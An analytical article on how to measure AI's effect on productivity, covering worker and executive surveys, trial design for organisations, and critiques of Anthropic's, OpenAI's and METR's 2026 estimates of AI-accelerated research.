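Saved time can also go into new tasks. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, all in occupations where chatbots should be useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average. About 8 per cent of workers, including some who didn't use chatbots, said the tools had created new tasks for them. Teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had used a chatbot for homework.

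Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours by 2024, with confidence intervals that ruled out effects larger than 1 per cent. Pay is a poor measure of output, though the result is often cited as evidence that AI does nothing for productivity. They estimated that only 3 to 7 per cent of the gain from saved time reached workers' pay. Even at 7 per cent, a 3 per cent time saving would raise pay by only 0.2 per cent, too little for the study to detect. The result on hours is more informative, since it shows that staff didn't work noticeably shorter weeks. The saved time went into more work, better work or slack, and pay records can't show which.

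### What executives say about their companies

The survey in which nearly nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, three central banks and an Australian university put the questions to existing panels of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The American and British panels verify their members' identities and don't pay them, which matters because impostors can make up a large share of respondents in paid online surveys of executives.

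The survey defined productivity as sales per employee. Respondents reported an average gain from AI of 0.29 per cent over the previous three years. Since 89 per cent reported no effect, the rest must have averaged a gain of about 2.6 per cent. Executives may easily miss a small effect, such as half a per cent over three years, because sales per employee change for many reasons. The 89 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that AI hasn't transformed most firms than that it has done nothing for them.

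The same executives expect productivity to rise by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and the American ones expect about 2.3 per cent. About half of the average gain would come from employing fewer people, because the executives expect output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent. American employees expected a productivity gain of only 0.9 per cent.

Baslandze and colleagues, several of whom work for the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, surveyed 734 senior financial executives in the United States near the end of 2025. They measured productivity in two ways. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker, and they also asked separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. The second pair of answers gives an implied gain:

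implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

For 2025, the gain implied by the executives' answers about revenue and staff numbers averaged 0.6 per cent. When asked directly about output per worker in the same survey, the same executives put the gain at about 1.7 per cent in small firms and 2.1 per cent in large ones, roughly three times as much.

The researchers think the difference probably reflects delay, along with quality improvements that customers haven't yet paid for, as the J-curve predicts. In support, they note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is close to the implied gain those executives expected for 2026, which averaged 1.8 per cent. But both numbers are the same executives' opinions, and optimism would produce the same match. Revenue and staffing records for 2026 would be a better test.

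The survey also suggests that measurements of saved time may miss the main source of company gains. In 2025, the firms with the largest implied gains tended to be those using AI to improve their products or reach customers. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs did no better than others. Motives and industry together explained only about 6 per cent of the differences between firms, so the pattern is weak. Winning customers can also mean taking them from competitors, in which case one firm's gain overstates the gain to the economy.

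### The newest official figures

US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, reported in November (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026)). Manufacturing productivity grew at only 0.3 per cent. On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the overall figure to 4.9 per cent, mainly because the economy had grown faster than first estimated (Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026)).

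An annual rate shows what would happen if the quarter's growth continued for a year. The actual rise over the three months was about 1.2 per cent. Quarterly rates also vary a lot. The annual rate was 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but productivity grew only 2.1 per cent over the following year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which predates the December revision. The revision should raise the 2.1 per cent figure to about 2.4 per cent if the earlier quarters don't change.

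Productivity growth of more than 2 per cent a year is about twice the rate that prompted Solow's remark. Rogelberg reports that Brynjolfsson estimated growth of 2.7 per cent for 2025 and attributed it to firms starting to benefit from investing in AI. Weak hiring in a growing economy fits that view, but it also fits a slowdown in hiring for other reasons, particularly if firms took on fewer beginners, which would by itself raise average productivity.

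Some of the improvement came from revising the count of hours worked. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year because it found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Its estimate of output stayed the same.

Growth of 2.2 per cent a year adds up to nearly 7 per cent over three years. The executives in the four-country survey credited AI with about 0.3 per cent over a similar period, or about a twentieth of the American total. That comparison leaves out gains at new firms, and it applies a four-country average to the United States, where executives are more optimistic. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimated that US productivity had grown by 1.9 per cent more than expected since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, Rogelberg reports.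 Even if AI caused all of that, it would be far smaller than the gains vendors claim. If every worker saved twelve hours in a forty-hour week, as Glean's survey suggests, and used them for equally productive work, output per hour would rise by 43 per cent.

### When a company has no gain to show yet

The history of computers lets any company explain disappointing results by claiming to be at the bottom of a J-curve. The claim is more believable if the company has paid for the reorganisation that is supposed to bring the later gain. Most firms in the Federal Reserve survey had not spent much. The median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $357, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. A firm that has bought licences and changed nothing else is like a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts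 and belts.

A firm that has reorganised should be able to say how many hours it spent doing so, which figure it expects to improve and by when. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results suggest that one year is too short to judge, because the largest returns to computers appeared after five to seven years. AI may produce returns sooner, since firms can rent it without buying equipment and better models arrive every few months. But frequent new models also make it easier for a firm to restart the waiting period, so a reader should write down the original date.

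Teams that reorganised early can be compared with teams that received the same tool but kept their old way of working. If the reorganised teams aren't ahead in sales, cleared cases or hours paid after two or three years, the company's explanation is probably wrong. If they are ahead, an average over all the company's licence holders will understate what the tool could do for the teams that haven't reorganised.

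## How to run a measurement others can rely on

An organisation can avoid many of the errors in published figures if it plans the measurement before it hands out the tool. Once everybody has access, there is nobody left to compare them with, and often no record of how long the work used to take.

### Fixing the outcome and the baseline

If a benefits office with 60 teams wants to know whether an AI assistant helps, its managers should write a plan before they start measuring. The plan should name one main outcome, such as correct decisions per paid hour, along with the groups they will compare, the date they will stop counting and the calculation they will run. They should then give the dated plan to someone outside the project. This practice, which researchers call pre-registration, makes it much harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards.

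By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. An office that tracks ten unrelated outcomes therefore has a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if the tool does nothing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, sets a stricter threshold of one in 200 for new claims about AI, which would cut that chance to about 5 per cent. It also recommends fixing the version of the model, because a supplier may otherwise update it partway through the trial. Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the recommendations turn out better.

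The plan should include at least one measure of quality that doesn't depend on how people feel about the work. Alibaba gave a random selection of customer-service agents on its shopping site Taobao an assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these agents finished chats sooner and got higher ratings, but there was no detectable change in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. If Alibaba had measured only ratings, it would have concluded that the assistant improved service.

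The baseline is a record of the same outcomes for each team before the trial. Twelve months is better than three because it covers seasonal changes in the work. The baseline also lets the office check that the groups were alike at the start, and reduces the number of teams the trial needs.

### Choosing who gets access

The office can vary access in several ways:

| What varies | Main cost | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
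|---|---|---|---|
| Access for each task | Everyone does some work without AI | Differences between people | Staff hold back tasks that suit AI, so the gain looks too small |
| Access for each person | Some staff go without for the whole trial | Holding back tasks | Keen users refuse to join and colleagues share the tool, so the gain looks too small |
| Access for each team | Needs many teams | Sharing within a team | Keen teams may refuse to join, so the gain looks too small |
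| The date each team gets access | Slower rollout | Managers putting their best teams first | No comparison once everyone has access, so late costs go uncounted and the gain looks too large |
| The tool, on one fixed task | Paying people for work the office may not need | Differences in which tasks people choose | The task may suit AI more or less than normal work does |
| Nothing (before and after) | Almost none | Lasting differences between people, if the same staff stay | Anything else that changed, in either direction |

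In the first four designs, a lottery should decide who gets access and when, and somebody who doesn't manage the teams should run the lottery. In the fixed-task design, a lottery decides which tool each person uses.

Randomising people can also make the gain look too large if staff choose their cases from a shared queue. Those with the tool may finish sooner and take more of the easy cases, leaving harder ones for everyone else. On Taobao, software matched customers to agents by the same rule throughout the experiment, so agents had less opportunity to choose easy cases.

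Randomising when each team gets the tool is often the easiest design for staff to accept, because everyone gets it in the end. The benefits office could draw lots to give the tool to 15 teams each quarter, which leaves 45 teams to compare with in the first quarter, 30 in the second, 15 in the third and none in the fourth. To count costs that appear after nine months, the office would have to keep some teams waiting longer.

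Whichever design it uses, the office should compare everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, including those who never opened it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect that the lottery removed. If the offer raises output by 6 per cent and 60 per cent of the staff offered the tool use it, the gain per user is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 per cent, assuming the tool has no effect on those who don't use it. The 6 per cent is the better guide when deciding whether to buy licences for everyone, while the 10 per cent estimates how much the tool helps the people who use it. Ni and colleagues report both kinds of estimate.

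### A staggered rollout in customer support

The best-known study of a staged introduction is the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer support, though the dates were not set at random. A large American software company gave its agents an AI assistant, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, which is now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful today as an example of method.

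Agents needed a three-hour training session before they could use the assistant, and only two people gave the training. The company's contract also capped the number of users. Colleagues on the same team therefore started at different times. In the average team, 5 per cent of agents had access in October 2020 and 70 per cent in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 agents and 3 million chats, and 1,636 of the agents used the assistant during the study.

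The main outcome was the number of customers' problems an agent resolved per hour. The same records give very different gains depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|
| Agents with the assistant and agents who never got it (2.5 and 1.7 problems an hour) | 47% |
| Agents with the assistant and the same group beforehand (2.5 and 2.0) | 25% |
| Adjusted for month and location | 23.9% |
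| Each agent's own record, also adjusted for experience | 15.2% |

The 47 per cent figure is far too high because managers chose which agents got AI first, and those agents were already resolving more problems than the rest. Comparing each agent with their own earlier performance removes that difference. The adjustment for experience matters because new agents improve quickly with or without AI.

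Managers might still have given the AI tool first to agents who were about to improve. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when the first person in each agent's team got access, which depended much less on how good that agent was. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour, so favouritism probably hadn't inflated the 15 per cent gain.

The average chat became 8.5 per cent shorter, and agents could also handle more chats at once, so a company that measured only the length of chats would have missed nearly half of the gain. The share of problems resolved rose from 82 per cent by 1.3 percentage points, an increase that could be chance, and customers were about as likely to recommend the company as before.

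The study leaves out the cost of the assistant. If an agent costs £20 an hour and the assistant £1, resolving 15 per cent more problems per hour means resolving only 9.5 per cent more per pound. Some of the firms that employed the agents also did not record quality for everyone, so the main result covers only part of the workforce.

The company did run a small randomised pilot in August 2020, with about 50 workers. The researchers had no information on the control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all the other workers who didn't have the assistant. The result was similar to the main one, but this comparison lost most of the benefit of randomising.

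### How many teams a trial needs

Even with complete records, 50 workers may be too few. The number of teams needed depends on how much teams differ from one another and how small a gain the organisation wants to detect:

teams in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ gain)²

The spread is the standard deviation of output between teams, as a percentage of the average. The 1.96 allows a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. For a 10 per cent gain among teams that differ by 30 per cent:

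2 × 7.84 × (30 ÷ 10)² = 141.1, or 142 teams in each group

The trial needs 284 teams in all. Because the formula squares the ratio, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many teams. With the stricter threshold of one in 200, the total for a 10 per cent gain rises to 480.

Good records from before the trial help a great deal. If the correlation between a team's output before and during the trial is 0.8, comparing each team with what its own record predicts cuts the number needed by 64 per cent:

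| True gain | Teams needed | Teams needed with a good baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,130 | 408 |
| 10% | 284 | 102 |
| 20% | 72 | 26 |

Few organisations have 284 teams doing similar work, and pilots usually involve far fewer. Suppose a department with no baseline runs a trial with ten teams using AI and ten without. The difference between the groups would have to reach about 26 per cent to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 10 per cent, the pilot will miss it nearly nine times in ten, and any significant gain it measures will be at least two and a half times the true one.

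A trial that randomises teams needs more people than one that randomises individuals. Members of a team share a manager and a workload, so their results rise and fall together. If differences between teams account for a tenth of the variation between people, a trial with teams of ten needs 1.9 times as many people. An organisation that analyses the trial as if it had randomised individuals will publish a confidence interval that is too narrow.

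### When staff refuse to work without AI

Randomly deciding which tasks developers do with AI works only if they accept the result, and many no longer do. After developers withheld tasks from its late-2025 experiment, METR considered several alternatives. It could run shorter experiments and pay more, to give people more reason to work without AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all their tasks or none. That would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects it would drive away more of the keenest AI users and make AI's effect harder to detect.

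Another option is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same job, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight:

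8 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8 times as fast

The task suits a trial well because anyone can run the finished script and time it, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion or participants' estimates.

The 1.8 compares two AI models, so it isn't the gain from using AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, the gain from Fable 5 would be less than 1.8. To measure that gain, somebody would have to compare Opus 4.6 with unaided work, which would bring back the problem of refusals.

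The measure also depends on how quickly progress slows. Suppose people using Opus 4.6 cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in four hours, then to 19 after eight. People who reached 19 minutes in 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast, but at that point their script would be only about a minute quicker than the other group's. If they went on to reach a speed the other group could never match, the 1.8 would understate the difference. The eight hours also count only people's active time. They leave out computing costs and any time when the AI worked alone. And one optimisation task with a clear target isn't enough to tell how much faster Fable 5 makes research in general.

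Organisations can sometimes learn from an unplanned loss of access to a tool. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users on the code-sharing site GitHub switched to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a holiday.

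When users had Fable 5, the share of their proposed code changes merged into the project's main code within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the effect could be zero. But this share had little room to rise, since it was already about 93 per cent. In a sample of 2,019 changes, people had accepted their own changes 95 per cent of the time, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality.

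Hua counted finished work only in a separate analysis of developers who upgraded to other new models. They had 2.4 per cent more changes accepted per week than developers who didn't switch, with an interval from 4.9 per cent fewer to 10.2 per cent more. That range includes a useful gain, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports.

An employer could copy the method with a better outcome measure, using a service outage or a gap between two contracts. But in the customer-support study, agents who had used the assistant still did better during its outages than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Comparing normal days with outages would therefore have understated the gain, and would overstate it where people have lost skills.

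An organisation that can only run a survey should ask about value as well as speed, because METR expects answers about speed to overstate the gain in value.

### Grading, counting and publishing

Graders should mark a random sample of work from both groups without knowing which is which. Removing names and tool labels may not be enough, because AI writing can be easy to recognise. After marking, the organisation can ask graders to guess which pieces involved AI. If they are right much more than half the time, their opinion of AI may have affected the marks. Two people should also mark some of the same pieces. If their marks differ widely, the marking is too inconsistent to detect a modest change in quality.

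The office should keep counting appeals, corrections and other upkeep for at least a year, while some teams still wait for the tool. The tool's costs should include licences, computing, technical support, and the hours staff spend on training and on checking each other's AI work. The results should include everyone who was in the lottery, even teams that gave up on the tool.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a useful test for the final claim, which is whether it fits into one sentence that names the people, the tool, the effect, the comparison, the period and the limits. The benefits office might write:

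> Among 60 benefits teams, those randomly chosen to be offered the assistant made 6 per cent more correct decisions per paid hour between January and June than those still waiting for it (95 per cent confidence interval: −3 to 15). Other departments would need their own trial.

That result isn't significant, but the office should publish it anyway. Other departments could combine it with their own results, and several inconclusive trials may give a clear answer together. The office should also list every pilot it started and how many people remained at each stage.

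A company that can't publish its records can let an outsider examine them, though readers may still see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### A checklist

A firm with 20 staff can't randomise teams, but it can toss a coin for each task to decide whether to use AI. If the time a task takes typically varies by 50 per cent, 88 tasks are enough to detect a 30 per cent saving. Detecting a 10 per cent saving would take 784 tasks, so a small firm that finds no effect in a month has ruled out only a large effect.

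| | Small firm, one month | Large organisation, a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Total minutes for one common type of task, including checking | One main outcome and one measure of quality, in a dated plan held outside the project |
| Baseline | Times for the same type of task from the weeks before, if anyone kept them | Twelve months of records for every team |
| Access | A coin toss for each of about 90 tasks | A lottery for the date each team gets the tool, with some teams waiting until the end |
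| Refusals | Ask staff which tasks they held back | Compare two models, or use interruptions in access |
| Quality | A colleague marks 20 pieces from each group without knowing which used AI | Several graders who don't know, plus complaints, appeals or repeat contacts |
| Later costs | A date in the diary, three months on, to count corrections | Upkeep hours and failures for at least twelve months |
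| Money | Licences and training time | Also computing, support and reviewers' time |
| Report | The result, even if it is zero, and the number of unfinished tasks | Every pilot, everyone who dropped out, and data that an outsider can check |

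## What AI companies report about their own research

Forecasters of AI progress closely follow what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own research. The companies offer counts of code, staff polls, usage records and grades that AI models gave to work by AI models. Neither Anthropic's June 2026 report nor OpenAI's September 2026 report contains a randomised comparison of researchers with and without AI.

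### Anthropic's code count and staff poll

Anthropic gives two baselines for its eightfold rise in code. The opening of the June report compares engineers' current output with their output "from 2021-2025", and a later passage compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 alone. Code per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025, so the two multiples can't be the same. Suppose engineers added 1 unit a day from 2021 to 2024 and 2 units a day in 2025, which makes the five-year average 1.2. If they now add 8 units:

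compared with 2024: 8 ÷ 1 = 8 times

compared with 2021–2025: 8 ÷ 1.2 = 6.7 times

The opening also describes what engineers do "on average", while the later passage describes the "typical" engineer, and a few very prolific people could raise the average above what a typical engineer does. These differences are small compared with the doubt about what a line of code is worth, but a forecaster who copies the figure needs to know which version it is.

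Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The true share is probably higher. If people had written the other 20 per cent by hand, each engineer would be writing about 1.6 times as much unaided code as in 2024 (a fifth of eight times as much), yet one employee said they had written none for about five months. Anthropic says that its records miss some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software. Even an accurate share would not measure speed, because Claude could write every line while engineers spent as long directing and checking it as they used to spend writing code themselves.

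Two things support the code figures. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to pad the count. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, the count exaggerated the gain more in late 2025 than it does now, and useful output has since grown faster than the number of lines.

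The staff poll with the fourfold median covered 130 people from Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. Respondents were asked to compare their output using Mythos Preview, which was then Anthropic's strongest model, to their output without any AI. The comparison was limited to the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which is useful because it should exclude "Cadillac tasks" like the academic's website. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers can overestimate their gains.

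Critics have asked for more detail about such polls. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it, and suggests that Anthropic stop publishing the survey if it doesn't consider it informative. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

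Individual success stories need the same care. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it was probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

### When Claude grades Claude

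Anthropic measures how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks by having another copy of Claude judge each session. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026.

This rule can make the success rate too low, because doubtful sessions count as failures, or too high, because unnoticed mistakes count as successes. Users may correct Claude less because they check less, as reviewers did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. The judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is judging, which Anthropic could test by having people grade a random sample of the same sessions. The rise of 50 percentage points is better evidence than the level, provided the judge and the kinds of task stayed the same. Anthropic warns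 that changes in workload can cause short-term swings.

The result of another Anthropic test depended heavily on the choice of cases. Its researchers found 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had taken a wrong turning, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion from one of the models, Mythos Preview, to the person's choice 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's choice had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model would win roughly 40 per cent of the time overall. Anthropic acknowledges that the 64 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison, and uses it to track progress from one model to the next.

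The best-measured result in the June report is a speed test, which doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. However, the task has a fixed goal and a clear score, which most research lacks. Anthropic also cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs won't speed up by anything like 52 times.

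In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of figure, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work. Claude did most of the rating here too. Leading a piece of work isn't the same as speeding it up, but the share does allow a rough calculation. If the 26 per cent took no human time at all, and staff did the rest exactly as before, the gain would be:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times

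The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because people still have to check what Claude does, and some of the work it leads may not have been done otherwise.

### OpenAI's usage and success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, relies more on usage data. Before June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and says its records cover most but not all use of agents.

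In August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI put the October figure at $2,400 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November. Over 230 working days, that would be about $550,000 a year, so output per researcher now leaves out an input that may cost as much as the researcher. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but the computing power its agents use isn't available for experiments or customers.

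OpenAI also reported that its researchers were producing about seven times as much code, similar to Anthropic's eightfold figure. The agreement is weak evidence that researchers at either company have become several times more productive, because AI makes code longer at both companies and coding is only part of the job.

The number of experiments per person running them also reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown greatly since 2025, so people could have run more experiments even without agents. Fewer people were also posting in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. This is harder to explain away, because OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another channel staffed by people, the count didn't rely on anyone's estimates, and researchers had no reason to change their behaviour to affect it. But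 it shows only that agents now answer some questions, not how much time this saves.

The success rate comes closest to measuring finished work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had done what researchers asked and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. The company reported in November that agents working without help completed 46 per cent of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

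Researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, so the figure doesn't mean that agents do 46 per cent of all research tasks of that length. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of the tasks were uncertain, the true rate could be anywhere from 37 per cent (all of them failed) to 57 per cent (all of them succeeded). Failures may be harder to confirm than successes, or easier, so the share of uncertain cases ought to appear beside the rate. Anthropic counts doubtful sessions as failures, which is one reason not to compare the two companies' success rates.

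The success rate can change with the mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and on 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52 per cent. If monitoring grew to 70 per cent of the total, it would be 63 per cent. OpenAI's September data show that researchers had begun to use agents much more for monitoring. But as agents improve, researchers also give them harder work, which lowers the rate and hides some of the improvement. OpenAI limits both effects by grouping tasks by length, but tasks of the same length can still differ a lot in difficulty.

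The usefulness of agents can also rise faster than their success rate. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to spend the three hours.

23% success: 0.5 + (0.77 × 3) = 2.8 hours, a saving of 11 minutes

46% success: 0.5 + (0.54 × 3) = 2.1 hours, a saving of 53 minutes

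The success rate has doubled, and the time saved is almost five times as large. If the success rate were below about 17 per cent, the researcher would lose time by trying the agent.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That fits the definition, but a reader who imagines an intern working alone for days will expect too much.

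OpenAI also surveyed its researchers about what they would give up to keep their agents, much as METR had asked people about their pay. Researchers didn't have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. But their answers measure how much they like having agents, which includes being spared dull work, and that may not speed up research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR interviewed around fifteen Anthropic staff and examined benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power spent on training. Anthropic did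 not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR asked how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, whereas the companies' own reports asked how much faster people worked. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

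Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The result depends on how the index is built and which models are in it:

| Analysis | How many times faster scores rose after October 2025 |
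|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that most of the wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, comes from assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A forecaster should therefore use the wider range, since the narrower interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

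METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may make its past progress look slower than it was, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case including them makes 1.4 too low. Scores are also approaching the benchmarks' maximum, which can hide progress by the newest models.

METR also had scores for models Anthropic had not released, so the check showed something that public models could not. Anthropic's scores jumped with the first Mythos model, and until November a reader could argue that this was a one-time jump and that progress had since returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems), accepts that the public data allowed this argument but says the unreleased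 models rule it out. He notes that adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's own publications, to 1.9.

Both explanations could be partly right. The pseudonymous forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a one-off jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. dprkay left out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and had only a handful of points, so the 1.63 is no more reliable than the 1.9. But the difference matters to anyone extending the line, since a jump may not happen again.

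#### How much of it is due to AI

Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase the growth of computing power for training. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra is 0.9, so AI's part would make progress about 1.7 times as fast by itself:

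1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72

METR calls the 80 per cent figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. The reasons for the figure are among the material that Anthropic removed, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. Companies use computing power to test ideas as well as to train finished models, and a company whose researchers became faster would have good reason to buy more for experiments. In his formula, progress depends on researchers' labour raised to the power of 0.55 and experimental computing power raised to the power of 0.45. If AI tripled researchers' labour and the company tripled experimental computing power beyond its normal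 growth, progress would be 3 times as fast.

AI alone: 3^0.55 = 1.8 times

computing power alone: 3^0.45 = 1.6 times

AI alone would have provided 0.8 of the extra 2, or about 42 per cent. But if the calculation starts with the computing power, which alone provides 0.6, AI accounts for the remaining 1.4, or 68 per cent. The inputs multiply each other, so no single share is correct. Judging a claim such as "80 per cent due to AI" requires knowing what would have happened without AI, and whether the company would still have bought the extra computing power.

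Another reason for caution is that progress on this kind of index has nearly doubled in speed before, without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, which designed the original index, found that the best score from any developer began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At that time Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. The earlier speed-up also means that METR's comparison period was already a fast one for the industry, so the recent acceleration comes on top of it.

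#### What METR could not show or settle

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted evidence including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of this material. Anthropic said it withheld the material to avoid helping other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

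Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It has some reason to be gentle with companies because it depends on them for access, and it admits that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. One of its team members discussed a job at Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. According to Mowshowitz, most of the evaluators had not expected a large acceleration, so they don't seem to have simply found what they expected.

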